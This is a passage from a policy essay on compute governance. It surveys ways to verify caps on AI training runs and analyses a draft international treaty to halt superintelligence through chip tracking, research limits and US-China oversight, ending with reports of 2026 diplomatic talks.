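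A high cap does less to answer the objection about power. A government that controlled only the few dozen largest clusters would watch hardly anyone, but it would control the machines that run the most capable AI. It could also extend its controls to smaller clusters later, much as governments found new uses for SWIFT. Aguirre suggests requiring permission from several parties, and Bostrom suggests the same for surveillance systems but leaves open how likely such safeguards are to work.

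Bostrom also gives a reason to build controls early. A careful project started in calm times might prevent a harsher one started in a crisis. This is a good argument for setting up a cap while it affects only a few companies, provided the law also makes the controls hard to widen.

### Checks that keep the work private

If a check revealed only whether an operator had obeyed the cap, inspectors could watch more clusters without learning much about their owners. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a regulator might receive a single bit of information, yes or no. Information barriers in nuclear arms control are a partial precedent, since they let inspectors confirm that a warhead complies with an agreement without learning its secrets.

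Petrie and colleagues describe a method called compute accounting, in which a developer would supply verifiable receipts for everything its data centers had run. The receipts would show that none of the work belonged to a prohibited training run and that the total matched the full capacity of the developer's chips, leaving no spare computing time in which to hide a large run. Inspectors could test the receipts by re-running some of the work, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "a tall order" because it would require a data center that all parties trusted with their secrets.

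Ansari cites an assessment that detailed checks were not yet possible without seeing a customer's code or data. Attestation by the chips themselves is becoming feasible, but not yet at the scale of large training runs.

Other researchers are trying to check the work from outside the chip. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the inspector records hashes, or short digital fingerprints, of all the data entering and leaving a data center. The operator must later show that its declared work matches the hashes.

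Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current that a GPU drew over 23.4 hours. A detector that had learned only from permitted work (idling and running finished models) flagged at least 99.9 percent of the periods of prohibited training, even when the training used any of five methods of disguise. But an operator can corrupt the detector by secretly training a model while the inspector records the permitted work, and the detector may then miss later training.

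These methods would help to enforce a cap, but they are not the mechanism that Schneider-Joseph was looking for. Kimpson's detector can distinguish training a model from running a finished one, but it can't distinguish training on data about dangerous pathogens from training on weather data. Enforcing a cap requires only counting computation, so inspectors would not need to know the purpose of the work. However, a cap would also block the training of harmless models that exceed it. That would rarely happen at 10^27 FLOP, but a cap of 10^23 could stop a good deal of ordinary research.

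The checks also work only at data centers that inspectors know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* explicitly excludes undeclared chips, so governments would need another way to find them.

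## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence by tracking chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which governments would locate nearly every AI chip in the world. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to stop everyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which they think may take decades. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They call the treaty's thresholds guesses and acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign.

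### What developers could still train

The treaty would ban new training runs of more than 10^24 FLOP. That is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap and less than the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used for V3. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report it to a new international office, the Coalition Technical Body, show the office's staff all the code and data, and use only approved training methods. Smaller runs would need no permission, because models of that size have so far seemed harmless. The office could allow larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

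By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. The treaty would let people keep using these models but cap any further training of them at 10^23 FLOP. This leniency depends on when governments sign. In August 2025, the treaty's drafters thought that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to help much in creating superintelligence. If governments signed only after somebody had built a model that could, inspectors would also have to check what people ran, which is much more intrusive than checking what they trained.

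### Sixteen chips

Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside declared sites. "Together" covers chips in the same building, chips linked by fast connections, and chips anywhere that work on the same task. Three ordinary eight-H100 servers in one building would break the rule. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many.

At the working rate used earlier, 16 H100s supply 16 × 3 × 10^14, or 4.8 × 10^15, FLOP a second:

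- A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 2.1 × 10^6 seconds, or 24 days.
- A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, about six and a half years.

Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years. They assume the chips reach half their peak speed and work on 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. These assumptions are safer for a regulator, because a rule-breaker would try to use the chips efficiently. Under them, a group that legally owned 16 H100s could start a secret run on the day the treaty took effect and cross the banned threshold two years later.

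### Finding the chips

Governments would look for the largest clusters first, on a schedule that roughly matches how long a cluster of each size would need to reach 10^24 FLOP under the paper's assumptions.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When governments should have found all such clusters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
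| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Owners would have to declare their clusters, and officials would compare the declarations with the sales records of chip and server makers. Officials could also interview the technicians who install cooling systems, pose as black-market buyers, and visit aluminum smelters, whose electricity use is high enough to hide a data center's. Governments could pay people to hand over their chips. Owners could keep their chips, but those with small clusters would have to move them into monitored data centers and use them remotely.

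Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be difficult to find. The treaty's main text still gives members only 120 days to locate and move every cluster above the limit. The appendix allows two years for the smallest of these, which is more believable.

Some researchers would monitor only new chips, because these will soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on how many chips escape monitoring, whatever their share of the total. They estimate that smugglers have already brought 100,000 to a million H100s into China. A thousand of those, hidden together, could cross the threshold for a banned training run in twelve days.

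Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factories that make processors and high-bandwidth memory, and continue until the chips were installed in a declared site. The treaty's governing council could also limit how many AI chips the world made each year, so that no country could build up a stock and then leave the treaty.

### Inspection between rivals

The United States and China would each run their own checks, because neither would trust an international office to catch the other cheating. The technical body would have to give both governments everything it learned. As in several nuclear treaties, members would also promise not to interfere with one another's satellites.

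At declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and re-run some of the declared work. They could also require slow connections between chips, which would prevent large-scale training with 2025 algorithms. If the technical body could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

Inspectors could also visit suspected sites, up to 20 times a year in any one country. The host government would have 24 hours to admit them, and in the meantime officials from other members could search vehicles leaving the site. The inspected country would have a say in who the inspectors were.

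Other recent proposals rely less on people at the site. The fingerprinting method and Kimpson's measurements of electric current cover only declared data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would rely mainly on each state's spies and the threat of sabotage. Scher and colleagues combine inspection of known sites with a search for hidden ones, so their plan covers more, but it requires each government to let its main rival's officials into its most valuable data centers. On-chip checks could eventually replace many of those visits, but Scher and colleagues expect reliable ones to take two to five more years to develop.

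Rivals have accepted such visits before. A 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to monitor each other's former missile factories for thirteen years. That treaty also had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2019, saying that Russia had broken it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, but four countries have acquired nuclear weapons outside it. Scher and colleagues think that even one superintelligence could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so their treaty would have to work better than either of these.

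### Why the treaty also limits research

Researchers could find ways to train stronger models on the permitted chips. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, one of the lower current estimates. To keep the same models out of reach, governments would have to shrink the permitted cluster just as fast, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Each machine in the Pluralis run did roughly a thirteenth of the work of an H100, so the limit would reach a single home computer of that kind after about five years, or after three if the requirement fell sixfold a year. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

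Progress might also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone cut the compute required about sevenfold. An approach unlike today's methods might need far fewer chips, and governments might have little warning of it.

The treaty would therefore have members ban or supervise research on four subjects: better methods for training general-purpose models, ways to spread training over small unmonitored sites, the manufacture of AI chips, and the design of faster or more efficient ones. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing diseases, would remain unrestricted.

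Governments would check compliance mainly by watching the people able to do this research. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment, and place auditors in organizations likely to break the rules. Intelligence agencies would look for secret projects. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and offers of asylum.

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. But the main chip companies employ about a million people, and millions more know the basics of AI. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, but are less confident that the agencies would notice a few researchers using ordinary computers to work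 on a new kind of AI.

Governments have restricted research before. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside the government. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb but dropped the case. AI research is harder to contain because private companies do most of it and much of it is already public. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that members of the treaty might treat a researcher's deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

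This is a large concession for anyone who hopes to govern hardware instead of people, because over decades a limit on chips works only if governments also limit what some people may study. But each control makes the other less intrusive. A researcher with a better algorithm still needs chips, so governments can watch specialists rather than everyone. If those specialists stop improving the algorithms, governments can also leave home computers alone. The result is much milder than Bostrom's freedom tag, but it depends on keeping ideas from spreading, which the American government failed to do with the RSA algorithm.

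A pause of a few years might not need the research limits. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. Governments might tolerate that if they only wanted time to prepare, but Scher and colleagues doubt that a few years would be enough to make superintelligence safe.

### Who decides

The treaty's Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China.

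| Decision | Who makes it |
| --- | --- |
| Change a training threshold | The technical body, unless the United States or China objects |
| Allow a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors, each of whom can refuse |
| Sell chipmaking equipment to a member | The United States and China together |
| Inspect a suspected site | The United States and China together |
| Amend the treaty | The United States and China together; other members can only make suggestions |
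| Use force against a project | Any member, with a review by the council |

A French university that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data center. ASML would need approval from both Washington and Beijing to sell an EUV machine to a South Korean factory. The Netherlands could still refuse a sale but could no longer approve one by itself. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, by contrast, each of the 42 members decides on its own exports, and any member can block a new entry on its control lists.

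Scher and colleagues argue that the United States and China lead in AI and are influential enough to bring in nearly everyone else, and that a small council can act quickly. They would let negotiators decide whether to add other countries, such as those with leverage over chip production. They think Taiwan could follow the rules without joining, as it does with nuclear inspections.

The veto would prevent China or the United States from changing the limits over the other's objection, but it would also shield both from scrutiny. Either could block an inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory or a finding that it had used force improperly. Each could still use its own intelligence agencies to investigate the other, but most other members would have much weaker ones.

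Members would not sell AI chips or the equipment for making them to countries outside the treaty. They would need the technical body's permission to sell those countries any other chip made with a 28-nanometer process or better, which includes the processors in modern phones. A member could leave after a year's notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

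The treaty would also let any member use force if it had "credible evidence" that someone, member or not, was trying to build superintelligence. Members should normally try sanctions first, but any of them could then sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data center without the council's prior approval. The attacking member would have to explain its reasons publicly, stop when the danger ended, and not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet software that destroyed Iranian centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

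The treaty would turn the deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed into law and set a clear line that states must not cross, which Abecassis found missing from their plan. But countries outside the treaty would not have agreed to that line. The draft invokes the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. Many lawyers would dispute that this right covers a strike on a data center, because the article refers to an armed attack.

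### Would the treaty lead to authoritarian rule?

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to centrally control AI facilities, monitor training and track researchers, but they argue that the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence and could control it, perhaps one to ten people would command the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. A halt would give societies time to create institutions for governing superintelligence. The paper notes that the American government already carries out extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research. It suggests narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards.

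The reply is persuasive if superintelligence is near and its owner could control it. But Scher and colleagues think no one knows how to control it and that the main danger is extinction. Their case for accepting the treaty's risks therefore depends mostly on the chance of extinction. They say many experts put that chance at around 10 percent, and they consider even that unacceptable.

They also compare the treaty with an unchecked race, although there are options in between. Aguirre's cap has the same aim but would need inspectors at only a few dozen clusters and wouldn't require limits on research. It would probably work for a shorter time, but it would give governments much less power to abuse.

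Schneider-Joseph's fear that rulers would use chip controls to stay in power applies mostly within countries. The United States and China could restrain each other abroad, but neither would have much reason to object if the other used the treaty against its own citizens. Every member would need an agency that knew who its AI researchers were and punished violations. A government could falsely accuse a troublesome scientist of doing restricted research. The scientist could turn to the national courts, but the treaty's dispute procedure is open only to governments. The offer of asylum is for people who report violations, so it might not cover someone falsely accused of one.

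The treaty would probably concentrate less power than a private monopoly on a working superintelligence, but far more than any existing control on chips. It would also have no end date, and an emergency power that lasts for decades is hard to distinguish from a permanent one. The draft lists possible conditions for lifting the treaty, such as years of success in making AI systems reliably safe, but leaves the details open.

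### How close governments are

Scher and colleagues describe a path to the treaty that starts with joint declarations, hotlines and voluntary information exchanges. The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. After a summit in Washington that month, they announced further exchanges on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

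The White House announced the talks as a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency reported that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). But the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored (TechRadar,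 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Even if both sides kept to it, it would not limit the AI systems anyone could train.

WGCU reports that when Trump announced the "joint guardrails" with Xi on 20 November, he said the technology "may be too super". According to the report, he didn't say when the two governments would negotiate the guardrails or how they would apply.

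Trump's other statements suggest that he would reject anything like the treaty. He has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA, though he said in Shenzhen that people had to be careful with the technology. Bessent said that the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. The United States had also tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up the American lead.

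At home the administration relies on an accord with companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies have until 31 December 2026 to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of their models, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. The treaty, by contrast, would send in inspectors from a rival government.

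Scher and colleagues think that political will would follow if leaders understood the danger. Some American politicians already want a halt. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay doubting that people could stay in control of a superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, reposted it and urged Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting until 2027.
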